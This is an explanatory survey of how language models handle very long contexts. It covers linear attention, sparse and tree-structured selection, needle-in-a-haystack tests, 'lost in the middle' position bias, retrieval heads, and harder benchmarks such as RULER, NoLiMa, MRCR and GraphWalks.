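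Every token contributes to M, but the model can't separate the contributions again. A head of size 128 has only 128 independent directions in which to store keys, so after a million tokens, each direction holds the equivalent of about 8,000 tokens. A conspicuous fact in uniform filler can stand out from this sum, but one clause among thousands of similar clauses is much harder to recover. The limit on what a fixed-size state can copy also applies here.

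Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tried to reproduce the method and failed. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) lists the company's 2024 post about the attempt, "A failed experiment", in its bibliography. The method did worse the more often the model had compressed text into the memory. This would be expected if the stored tokens interfere with each other, and it is a serious problem for a method meant for endless input.

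### Linear attention and hybrids

Linear attention uses a matrix like M for the whole text and has no KV cache. State-space models such as Mamba also keep a fixed-size state, with learned rules for which information fades. Like a recurrent network, both take the same time to process each token. Later designs improve φ, for example by building it from exponentials to make the weights more peaked, but the whole text still has to fit in a state of the same size.

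Hybrid models therefore keep some layers of full attention. Kimi Linear, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, so its cache is about a quarter of the usual size. Any token can still influence the answer in full detail through the full-attention layers.

However, the saving is a fixed factor. If three quarters of the layers in Llama 3.1 405B used linear attention, the cache for a million tokens would shrink from 516 GB to 129 GB. Attention in the remaining layers would still take 1.3 times as much computation as the parameters at a million tokens, and 13 times as much at 10 million.

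MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used full attention in only one layer in eight in MiniMax-Text-01, but returned to full attention in every layer for M2, released in October 2025. Its engineers said that the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on standard tests, but that larger hybrid models were weaker at multi-step reasoning. MiniMax had already built its software around the hybrid and had good reason to keep it, so the change is fairly strong evidence of a real loss in capability, at least for that design. Kimi Linear shows that other developers judged the trade-off differently.

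*Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, August 2026) makes a more direct comparison. Developers often convert a finished model to linear attention with a little extra training, because training a new one is expensive. The paper compares a dozen such conversions with a sliding window and four attention sinks, which needs no extra training. The tests used base models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters from the Phi, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families.

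On six short tests of knowledge and common sense, a window of only 64 tokens kept about 99% of the original score on average, and the best conversion did equally well. This mostly shows that such tests require little context. The differences were larger on tasks that need more of the text, as these results for Llama 3.1 8B show. LoLCATs is a conversion that combines linear attention with a small window.

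| Score (%) | Window of 512 with sinks | LoLCATs | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle test at 4,000 tokens | 23.0 | 5.8 | 99.8 |
| RULER tasks | 24.5 | 0.9 | 98.9 |
| LongBench (questions on real documents) | 18.7 | 6.0 | 29.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 49.2 | 0.6 | 50.8 |

BABILong scatters the facts needed for simple inferences through the text of novels. At a length of 4,000 tokens, a 256-token window scored 15%, compared with 3% for LoLCATs and 60% for full attention.

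If the needles were spread evenly, only one in eight would lie within the last 512 of 4,000 tokens, so the window's score of 23% suggests that the layers relay some information from beyond it. LoLCATs takes every token into its fixed-size state, but that state seems to have preserved less information than the window's layers relayed.

The 512-token window did not score higher on every test. On Qwen2.5 32B, it scored 17.4 on LongBench, while a conversion called QRWKV6 scored 27.3. On Qwen2.5 7B, the newer QRWKV7 scored higher on writing code and on BABILong, though the window had the better average over the long-text tests. The comparison also leaves out hybrids and models trained with linear attention from the start, so the title is broader than the experiments support. The experiments do show that a quick conversion to linear attention may be worse than dropping most of the text, and both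 score far below full attention on RULER.

### Learned selection

Selection keeps the keys and values of all tokens but uses only some of them for each query. Zhang (2026) writes in *The Sparse Attention Landscape* that selection became a standard component in 2025, when a DeepSeek paper on Native Sparse Attention won a best-paper award.

In the version called DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small indexer gives every earlier token a rough relevance score. The indexer uses little compute because it has fewer heads or works at lower precision. The model then applies full attention to a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens. The other tokens have no effect on that head's output for that query, but they remain in the cache, and the model may select them for the next query.

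The indexer still scans the whole text for each new token, so the work still grows with the square of the length. Suppose the indexer needs a twentieth of the work of full attention per token, and the model then applies full attention to 2,000 tokens. For the last token of a 100,000-token text, this takes as much work as 7,000 full comparisons, a 14-fold reduction. At a million tokens the reduction is 19-fold, but it can never exceed 20-fold. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues, 2026) reports that in real systems of this type, the indexer takes 60% to 90% of the time in these layers at lengths near a million tokens.

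Selection alone also leaves the cache at its full size. In addition to selecting entries, the attention in DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model designed for contexts of a million tokens, merges several neighbouring tokens into one entry. This reduces memory use and the number of entries to scan, but the model can no longer read those tokens separately in that layer. Lufkin and colleagues call methods that merge tokens "usually brittle" because nobody can know in advance which details a later query will need. They were promoting a rival method, but the argument is sound.

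Selecting a fixed number of tokens causes a different problem. The same number can be more than enough when the answer is in one sentence and too small when the task is to count every late payment in a ledger. If 5,000 entries matter and a head can read only 2,000, it will miss most of them, however good the indexer is.

### Searching a tree

A model can avoid scanning every token by searching summaries first. *Superlinear Multi-Step Attention* (Huang, 2026) describes a two-step version whose total work grows as n^1.5 for n tokens. With a million tokens, each query examines on the order of 1,000 candidates instead of a million.

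With more steps, the number of comparisons per query can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the text's length. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) builds a tree in which each summary covers 16 entries of the level below. For a text of about a million tokens, the top level has 4,096 summaries. The model keeps the best 256 and compares the 4,096 entries they cover. It again keeps the best 256 and reads the 4,096 tokens under them. This takes about 12,000 comparisons instead of a million, and a text a thousand times longer would require only about twice as many.

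The weak point is the summaries. If the summary of a chapter gives no hint of the one sentence that matters, the search never opens the chapter. Lufkin and colleagues, who work at the company Zyphra, designed their summaries with this in mind. In Zyphra Hierarchical Attention (ZHA), a summary estimates how much attention the tokens under it would receive in total, which for a query q and head size d depends on

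$$F(q)=\ln\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}$$

Computing F exactly requires reading all the keys k_j. But F is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of q, so a set of planes touching it from below approximates it well. ZHA stores up to 16 planes per summary, each touching F at a "reference query" learned in training, and estimates F(q) as the height of the highest plane at q.

The number of tokens ZHA selects also varies by query. At each level, it opens as few summaries as it needs to cover a chosen share p of the estimated attention. It opens few for a query with one clear match and many for a query whose attention is spread out.

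Lufkin and colleagues converted Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. They left its weights unchanged and trained only the reference queries, about 82,000 parameters, on a billion tokens. A six-level tree performed about as well as full attention on mathematics, coding and most long-text tests. On RULER, it scored 93.3% while reading 1% to 6% of the cache, compared with 96.0% for full attention.

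Zyphra's researchers also tested MiniMax Sparse Attention, which selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens. On LongBench v2, a harder set of questions about long documents, it scored 12.7 points lower than ZHA, although both read about 1% of the text. The researchers trained its indexer themselves, on the same frozen model, so a version built into a model from the start might do better.

RULER is an easy test for any method of this kind, and Zyphra's own measurements show why. Zyphra divided text of about 64,000 tokens into 16-token chunks and counted how many chunks a typical head needs to cover 90% of its attention.

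| Text | Share of chunks that holds 90% of attention |
|---|---|
| RULER | 2.3% |
| Coding tasks (SWE-bench Verified) | 11.7% |
| Novels | 15.0% |

RULER's filler contains little that matters to the answer, so skipping it does almost no harm. Skipping parts of a novel would do more harm to an analysis of it. The model also can't delete the tokens it skips for one query, because the tokens selected over many queries add up to most of the cache.

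Large reductions in computation come from deeper trees, but errors accumulate with depth. If each of six levels keeps 95% of the estimated attention, about 74% remains after all six. If each keeps 70%, only 12% remains, and accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition fell from 93.1% to 44.0% at this setting. Keeping a larger share per level as the tree gets deeper protects accuracy, but the search then opens nearly the whole tree, and computation becomes quadratic again.

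Zyphra has not released optimized software for ZHA, so the speed figures are calculated. By these estimates, ZHA becomes faster than dense attention at about 48,000 tokens and is around 400 times faster at a billion. The billion-token estimate assumes five levels that each keep 75% of the attention, which would leave about a quarter of it. Lufkin and colleagues tested quality only up to 256,000 tokens, and they say they don't know how well the method would work at the lengths where they predict the largest speedups.

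*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models* (Leng et al., 2026) tests selection on much longer texts and reports that models trained on 4,000 tokens still worked at 32 million, 8,000 times the training length. Selection may do more than save computation here, because a head that reads only a few chunks suffers less from dilution. But most of the text in the tests used, RULER and BABILong, is padding, so the result is good evidence that such a model can ignore 32 million tokens of padding and much weaker evidence that it could use that much relevant text.

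All of this is consistent with the lower bounds. Lufkin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieving arbitrary tokens from random text would require full quadratic attention. Their method relies on natural language being more orderly than random text. It is, but they checked how attention concentrates only up to 256,000 tokens.

### Questions for any "infinite context"

Researchers have used the word "infinite" for a window that forgets, for a matrix that blurs and for a search that skips. *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right*, a 2026 paper on selecting chunks, has the subtitle "Toward Infinite Context Modeling". Three questions bring out what a particular system offers:

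1. Which earlier tokens can still influence the answer? In a pure window, a token loses all influence once it is too far back for the layers to relay. Huang uses the term "structural non-exclusion" for the opposite property, that the design bars no position from selection. A developer can answer this from the design alone, without running a test.
2. In what form do they survive? The model may have each token's own keys and values, one entry for several tokens, or a single sum over the whole text. Memory use is a good clue, because a system whose memory stays the same size as the text grows cannot have kept every token separately.
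3. Who chooses them, and when? The designer of a sliding window makes the choice before seeing any text. A compressed memory settles what to keep while reading, before the user has asked anything. An indexer or a tree chooses for each new query, so the question can guide the search, but a relevant passage has no effect if the search ranks it too low.

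## Testing whether the model finds a fact wherever it is placed

A model that can attend to every earlier token may still miss a sentence on page 150 of a long document. The simplest way to test for this is to hide a fact in a long text and ask the model for it.

### The needle test

Researchers call this check "needle in a haystack", or the needle test. It works as follows:

1. Choose some filler, such as a collection of essays, and cut it to the first length to be tested.
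2. Make up a fact that the model cannot know from training, and a question that only this fact answers.
3. Insert the fact at a chosen depth, where 0% is the start of the text and 100% the end.
4. Give the model the text, followed by the question, and mark the answer right or wrong.
5. Repeat this for every combination of depth and length, preferably with several different facts.
6. Plot the accuracy as a grid, with length along one side and depth along the other.

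Greg Kamradt, a developer, popularized the test in November 2023 and published the code as *Needle In A Haystack*. His needle was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, and he placed it among essays by the investor Paul Graham. GPT-4, whose context window had just grown to 128,000 tokens, began to miss the needle when the text was longer than about 73,000 tokens, mostly when the needle was between 7% and 50% of the way through.

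The number of repetitions matters more than readers might guess from the colourful grids. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wenhao Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used three needles, 20 lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and 10 depths, for 600 tests per model. If a model passes all 600, its failure rate over the whole grid is very probably below 0.5%. But each cell has only three tests, and a model that fails 60% of the time at one depth and length would still pass all three about once in 16 attempts. Large grids are also expensive. With 20 lengths of up to a million tokens and 10 depths, the model reads 105 million tokens for a single needle, which would cost about $840 with Claude Fable 5.2 without caching.

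The longest well-known result comes from Google, which reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro found more than 99.7% of needles in texts of up to a million tokens and 99.2% at 10 million, several times the window it offered customers. Each needle gave a "magic number" for a named city, and the filler was again Graham's essays, repeated to reach the required length. This is strong evidence that a model can pick out one distinctive sentence at a distance of millions of tokens.

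### Claude 2.1 and the added sentence

A needle score also depends on the wording of the prompt. Claude 2.1, which Anthropic released in November 2023 with a window of 200,000 tokens, scored 27% on Anthropic's own needle test. When Anthropic began the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the score rose to 98%, as Willison noted in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (2023).

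Neither the model nor the documents had changed, so Claude 2.1 must have been able to find the sentence in most of the cases where it had failed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context prompt hack shows the weirdness of LLMs*, Anthropic explained that it had trained the model not to answer when a document gave too little support. One of the needles, placed in the middle of a legal text, declared November 21 "National Needle Hunting Day". A model trained to be careful may reasonably decline to rely on such a sentence.

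The first score therefore mostly measured how often the model declined to answer. A low score does not prove that a model cannot find the fact, and two models' scores are hard to compare unless the testers used the same prompt for both. The added sentence also makes the task easier, because the model copies out the evidence before it answers.

### Earlier signs that distant text hardly mattered

Before needle-in-a-haystack tests existed, researchers measured how much models used distant text by removing or scrambling it. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) did this with an LSTM. Cutting everything more than about 200 tokens back raised its perplexity by only about 1%. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back made no difference, but replacing them with other words did. The LSTM apparently retained information about the general topic of distant text but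 not its word order.

Attention should have done better. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it did, using books and the Routing Transformer, a sparse-attention model with a window of 8,192 tokens. The model's average perplexity stopped improving after 2,000 tokens of context, and shuffling or replacing the most distant 6,000 tokens did not notably change it.

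The model did make some use of distant text, though the average hid this. For words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens back, such as the name of a returning character, predictions kept improving as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. In one novel, the model predicted the heading "Chapter V" partly from "Chapter IV", 2,300 tokens earlier. When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V" as well, the probability the model gave the correct numeral fell to less than a 20,000th of its previous value. The model could use distant text, but predicting ordinary text rarely required it. Testing how well it does so requires questions that depend on distant text.

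### "Lost in the Middle"

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested this with 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, they gave the model 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens each. Only one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors, which a search system had ranked as the most relevant passages without the answer. The researchers then moved the passage with the answer to different places in the list.

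The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models were given 20 passages, about 3,000 tokens in all. The columns at either end show how each model did with no passages and with only the passage that contains the answer.

| Model | No passages | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Right passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
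| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |
| Claude 1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy forms the U-shaped curve the paper is known for, high when the answer is near the beginning or end of the passages and low in between. When the answer was in the tenth passage, the model did slightly worse than with no passages at all. It could answer many of the questions from its training, but it was prompted to use only the search results, so it relied on the passages and often failed to find the answer in them. With 30 passages, its accuracy when the answer was in the tenth fell to 50.5%.

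The other rows show a weaker effect of position than the paper's reputation suggests. For Claude 1.3, position made a difference of about 4 points, while the distractors lowered its score by 16 points even with the answer in the best position. MPT's results are similar, with an even larger drop from the distractors. LongChat did best with the answer at the start but gained little when the answer came last. So for two of the four models, having to choose among similar passages lowered scores far more than a bad position did.

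A larger window barely changed accuracy at any position, whether in the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo or the 100,000-token version of Claude 1.3. The U-shape remained when Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors or replaced them with random passages. It also appeared in GPT-4, though with higher accuracy.

Their second task used almost no natural language. The model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the identifier paired with a given one. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect, but the accuracy of the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst position in the 300-pair list, which was about 15,000 tokens long. It scored 100% on the same list when the researchers put the question before the data as well as after it. Because the model processes text from left to right, it can use the question while processing the pairs only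 if the question comes first.

But asking the question twice hardly changed the results with the Wikipedia passages, so it is mainly useful for exact lookups. It also stops the provider from reusing the cached documents for a different question.

### Where the bias comes from

One cause of position bias is the causal mask, the rule that a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Xinyi Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the mask favours the start of a text. Suppose "rain", "fell" and "it" appear in that order. In the first layer, "fell" takes in some information from "rain", so when "it" attends to "fell" in the second layer, it also gets more information from "rain". The first token is part of every later token's context, so its share grows with each layer. Wu and colleagues proved that in a network made only of attention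 layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added.

That result predicts an advantage for the start but none for the end. The missing part is the residual connection, which adds a layer's output to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. The last token's own information can then pass straight through the network. Suppose that each token gives equal weight to every token it can attend to, and that with residual connections, half of each new vector comes from the old one. The vector for "it" then has this make-up:

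| Share of the final vector from | rain | fell | it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 layers, attention only | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 3 layers with residual connections | 45% | 25% | 30% |

Even with three tokens, the middle one has the least influence. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the general law for long texts. Without residual connections, the influence of a token a fraction x of the way through the text, after H layers, is proportional to

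$$\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With three layers, a token 1% of the way into the context has 44 times the influence of one halfway through. Residual connections add a separate peak at the last token. Chowdhury measured the predicted U-shape in a 24-layer network with random weights, before training. Removing the rotary encoding barely changed the shape, since rotating random vectors leaves them random. The U-shape remained after training.

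This is good evidence that the design puts the middle at a disadvantage before training. But influence is not the same as accuracy, as Chowdhury acknowledges, and an untrained network cannot answer questions. The theoretical peak at the end is also only one token wide, so it cannot by itself explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with a whole passage placed last, because the question still came after the passage.

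Decay with distance can explain more of that. ALiBi lowers the scores of distant tokens directly, and rotary encoding can have a similar but weaker effect. In a simplified model with ALiBi's penalty, Xinyi Wu and colleagues show that this decay competes with the causal mask. After t layers with slope m, the greatest influence comes from a distance of about

$$x^*=\frac{t}{e^m-1}$$

tokens. For 32 layers, that is 49 tokens back with a slope of 1/2 and about 8,200 with a slope of 1/256. More layers move the peak towards the start of the text, and a steeper penalty moves it towards the end.

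Attention sinks, the first few tokens, which receive attention weight that isn't needed elsewhere, also seem to contribute to better recall of early items. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained small models to recall lists of 64 words. When they disrupted the sinks, the advantage of the first words disappeared and recall of the whole list got worse, but recall of the last few words was unaffected. At least in these models, the sinks therefore affect recall and are not just a by-product.

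The same experiments show how training shapes the curve. Models trained to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, while those trained to recall only the last one to seven words were most accurate at the very end. When Salvatore and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on both tasks together, accuracy was high at both ends of the list and lower in the middle. A larger Llama model trained the same way made almost no errors, although it also began its recall from either end of the list. The preference for the start also appeared in a recurrent network but not in T5, a Transformer that reads its input in both directions, which again suggests that left-to-right reading matters.

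Xinyi Wu and colleagues found something similar with small networks that looked up one of eight items. The U-shape appeared when the answer always came first or last during training, provided the network had a positional encoding, but not when the answer was equally likely to be anywhere. Real text may well resemble the first case, since titles and introductions are informative and the latest sentence usually matters most for predicting the next word.

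Different training can reduce the bias, as expected if training contributes to it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes FILM-7B, a version of Mistral 7B that Microsoft researchers trained on questions whose answers lay in short segments anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. This largely removed the weakness in the middle. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports a similar improvement in Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. At first, the model was worst at finding needles 30% to 80% of the way through texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, but the gap shrank as training on long texts continued. Both models kept their causal mask, so models can learn to find facts in the middle despite the mask, although it makes this harder.

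### The heads that do the retrieving

Only a few attention heads do most of the retrieval in a needle test. To identify them, Wenhao Wu and colleagues checked which token each head gave the most weight whenever the model wrote a token from the needle. If it was the same token inside the needle, they counted that token as copied by the head. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle it copies, averaged over the 600 tests.

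In models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. The 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, were disabled to test whether they cause the retrieval. Every model then found less than half of the needles. Disabling 50 random heads did much less harm. With some of the retrieval heads disabled, a model's answer might include the sandwich but omit Dolores Park. With all of them disabled, the answer was still fluent but named the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

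Disabling retrieval heads also lowered the score on questions about recent news articles, by up to 23%. The heads were largely the same before and after developers extended a model's window. Extending the window therefore seems to adapt an existing ability to greater distances, which may be why it takes far less training than building the model.

Given these results, most heads can spread their weight thinly or attend only to nearby text without affecting a needle test, as long as the retrieval heads still concentrate their weight and can attend to the whole text. But a method that limits every head to a window also prevents the retrieval heads from attending to text outside it. When the models made up an answer without any interference, their retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, the usual attention sink.

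### How much of the effect remains

By 2024, the U-shape was hard to reproduce in some tests. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with text near the end of the input, but often did better with text in the middle than at the start. *Counting-Stars* (2024) could not clearly confirm the effect and suggested that it depends on the task, the length and the model.

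*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent repeat of the 20-passage experiment. It used 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, but only 2.1 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. The gap for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023 was 22 points. Most models still did slightly worse when the answer was in the middle. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, so some of it could be chance. Letting DeepSeek's models reason at length before answering further reduced the differences between positions. The bias was often larger in the other languages, and DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 6.2 points in Arabic.

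The improvement is real, but this version of the test is easier because Li and colleagues filled the other 19 places with random passages instead of distractors. The text is also short by today's standards, at 20 passages.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, obtained much worse results with harder filler. They placed a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of a text made up of other such problems, either with worked solutions or without any answers. These are the percentages of correct answers for four 2026 models:

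| Model | Worked solutions, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | Unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 78 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 44 |

With worked solutions, three of the four models had almost no trouble with the middle of the text, even at the greater length, but all four lost at least 20 points with unanswered problems in a text an eighth as long. Each figure is based on only 50 problems, so small differences mean little, but these drops are too large to be due to chance.

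Position alone may not explain these errors. A model surrounded by unanswered problems may solve the wrong one. When the target problem was in the middle of the text, 76% of the wrong answers from five older models matched the answer to one of the other problems. When the filler was unrelated news and encyclopedia articles, four of those five models lost little or no accuracy at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. A poor position seems to do the most harm when the text contains similar material that the model could confuse with the target.

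The effect of position may be even smaller in everyday use. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 study which found that position matters only marginally when a search system supplies the passages. Misleading passages also appear in the favoured positions, which partly cancels out the advantage of those positions.

None of these experiments went beyond 128,000 tokens, so they offer only indirect evidence about the million-token windows on sale at the end of 2026. Developers' announcements don't provide direct evidence either. Zhang and colleagues checked the main results tables for the four models above and found no needle test, RULER or similar long-text test.

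### What a perfect score proves

Near-perfect needle scores are now common, according to a report by Chroma, a company that makes search software. The 18 models in the report still became less reliable as the input grew longer. A near-perfect score does rule out some serious faults, such as dropping the first half of the text. The positional encoding must still work at the tested length, the retrieval heads must be able to reach the whole text, and dilution can't be strong enough to hide a distinctive sentence.

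But the needle is unusually easy to find, partly because it often repeats the question. "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" shares eight consecutive words with Kamradt's needle, so a plain text search for those words would find it. The two-layer Transformer that copies text by finding where its last few words appeared earlier could finish the sentence without understanding it.

The needle also differs from the text around it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) defines the filler as passages irrelevant to both the question and the answer. A sentence about a magic number stands out among essays on start-up companies, especially when the essays repeat. A model might detect that the sentence is unusual before it processes the question, which would help a system that compresses its input, such as Infini-attention. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a model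 could retrieve any other sentence equally well.

Llama 4 Scout did well on Meta's needle tests but poorly on questions about much shorter stories. Similarly, Gemini 1.5's 99.2% score establishes an effective context length of 10 million tokens only for finding one conspicuous sentence.

Someone with a real archive can make the test more informative with little extra work by using the archive as the filler. With 400 invoices, for example, the needle could be a changed payment date on one of them, and the question could describe the customer without naming the invoice. The other 399 dates then act as distractors, and the question's wording no longer reveals the needle's location.

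## Testing whether the model can reason over the whole text

Finding one changed date among 400 invoices takes only one lookup. A model has to combine many entries to work out which customers usually pay late, or what someone owes after a year of payments and refunds. Since 2024, researchers have built harder tests than the needle test. In some, the model has to find several facts. In others, the question shares no words with the answer, or the answer appears nowhere in the text.

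### RULER and the first effective lengths

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, put together 13 tasks whose length they could set freely. Eight are variants of the needle test, for example with several needles or with needles as filler. Two ask for the commonest words in a long list, and two are questions about a passage placed among irrelevant ones. The last is variable tracking, which scatters statements like these through the filler:

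- VAR X1 = 12345
- VAR X2 = X1
- VAR X3 = X2

The model has to name every variable with the value 12345, so the answer is X1, X2 and X3. A search for "12345" would find only X1.

Hsieh and colleagues averaged the 13 scores at each length. They defined a model's effective length as the longest tested length at which its average was above 85.6%, the score of Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Window | Score at 4,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | Effective length |
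|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 | over 128,000 |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 64,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 96.5 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 | 64,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 95.5 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 32,000 |
| LWM 7B | 1 million | 82.3 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | under 4,000 |

All 17 models in the study were advertised as handling at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half passed at that length. Nearly all 17 had scored almost perfectly on the plain needle-in-a-haystack test.

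The effective lengths in the last column can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B fell less than a point short of the mark at 64,000 tokens, which halved its effective length, yet it did better than the 70B model at 128,000. Effective length also mixes how good a model is in general with how much it loses as the text grows. LWM lost only 17 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, while Llama 3.1 70B lost 30, but LWM got the worst effective length because it was below the mark from the start.

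The average is also weighted towards retrieval, because eight of the 13 tasks are needle tests. It therefore hides how badly Llama 3.1 8B did at combining information from the whole text.

Hsieh and colleagues looked more closely at the errors of Yi-34B, a model with a 200,000-token window. When the filler consisted entirely of needles, its accuracy fell by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens, slightly beyond the window. Asking for eight facts instead of one lowered accuracy by about 15 points. In one of the word-counting tasks, the prompt began with a worked example, and at 128,000 tokens the model copied over 80% of its output from that example. It never did this at short lengths. On questions about passages, the model did hardly better with a very long input than with no passages.

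### NoLiMa and questions that share no words with the answer

In most of RULER's tasks, the question repeats a word that appears next to the answer. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this cue. One needle is a sentence about a character called Yuki who lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that this opera house is in Dresden and make the connection while searching through thousands of other tokens.

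Dilution suggests why this gets harder with length. Suppose, as an invented example, that a literal match scores 13 above the other tokens and a match by association scores only 8 above them. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the associated token still gets 75% of the weight. In a text of 32,000 tokens, it gets only 9%, while a literal match would still get 93%. A model can therefore miss a connection in the longer text that it would make in the shorter one.

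The results fit this account. GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, scored 99.3% on very short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. To control for differences in general ability, Modarressi and colleagues set the threshold for effective length at 85% of a model's own score on short texts. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had an effective length of 2,000 tokens. Its effective length on RULER was 64,000 tokens with a similar threshold, so the change of task accounts for most of the 32-fold difference.

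Small models still struggle with the test. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. On an ordinary question-answering task, its score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. In the same paper, STRING, the method that relabels long distances as more familiar ones, added 9.5 points at 32,000 tokens but only 1.3 at 4,000. Unfamiliar distances thus seem to explain part of the loss with length, but not the low score at 4,000 tokens. The paper's own method, which adjusts the rotary encoding to the question, reached 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000.

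### MRCR and near-identical passages

In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the model reads a long invented conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing and repeats some of the requests. The model then has to reproduce one particular piece. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". In the hardest common version, the conversation contains eight pieces that answer the same request.

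This is awkward for attention because all eight poems match the request equally well. A head that uses only content would give each at most an eighth of its weight and produce a blend of all eight. To pick out the second, the model has to work out the order of the matches, which the distance between tokens doesn't directly provide. A random pick among the eight would be right 12.5% of the time.

Scores from different testers are not always comparable. The grading method OpenAI published with its dataset gives partial credit for text that resembles the right piece, while *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted only exact matches.

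### GraphWalks and following links

A GraphWalks prompt lists the links of a network. A tiny example is A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→A. In one type of question, the model must find a node's parents, meaning every node that links to it. Here, A's only parent is E. In the other type, the model must do a breadth-first search to find the nodes a given number of steps from a starting node. D and E are two steps from A.

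To answer a question about the parents of node A, the model has to find every link that ends in A, and the question specifies that target from the start. In a search from A, the model has to find A's links before it can identify B and C as the nodes whose links it needs next. If every node has two links and no two paths meet, a search of depth five takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 lookups, and a mistake in an early lookup carries into every later one that depends on it.

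The score is usually F1, which combines precision P (the share of the named nodes that are right) with recall R (the share of the right nodes that the model named):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that answers only "D" in the example has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67.

Results from Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, show that even a low score can overstate a model's ability. Four Qwen3 models scored 0 on both recall and MRCR at 128,000 tokens, where the input left no room in their context windows for an answer. All four scored 29.0 on GraphWalks, most likely because the right answer to 29% of the questions is an empty list, so a model that returns nothing gets them right.

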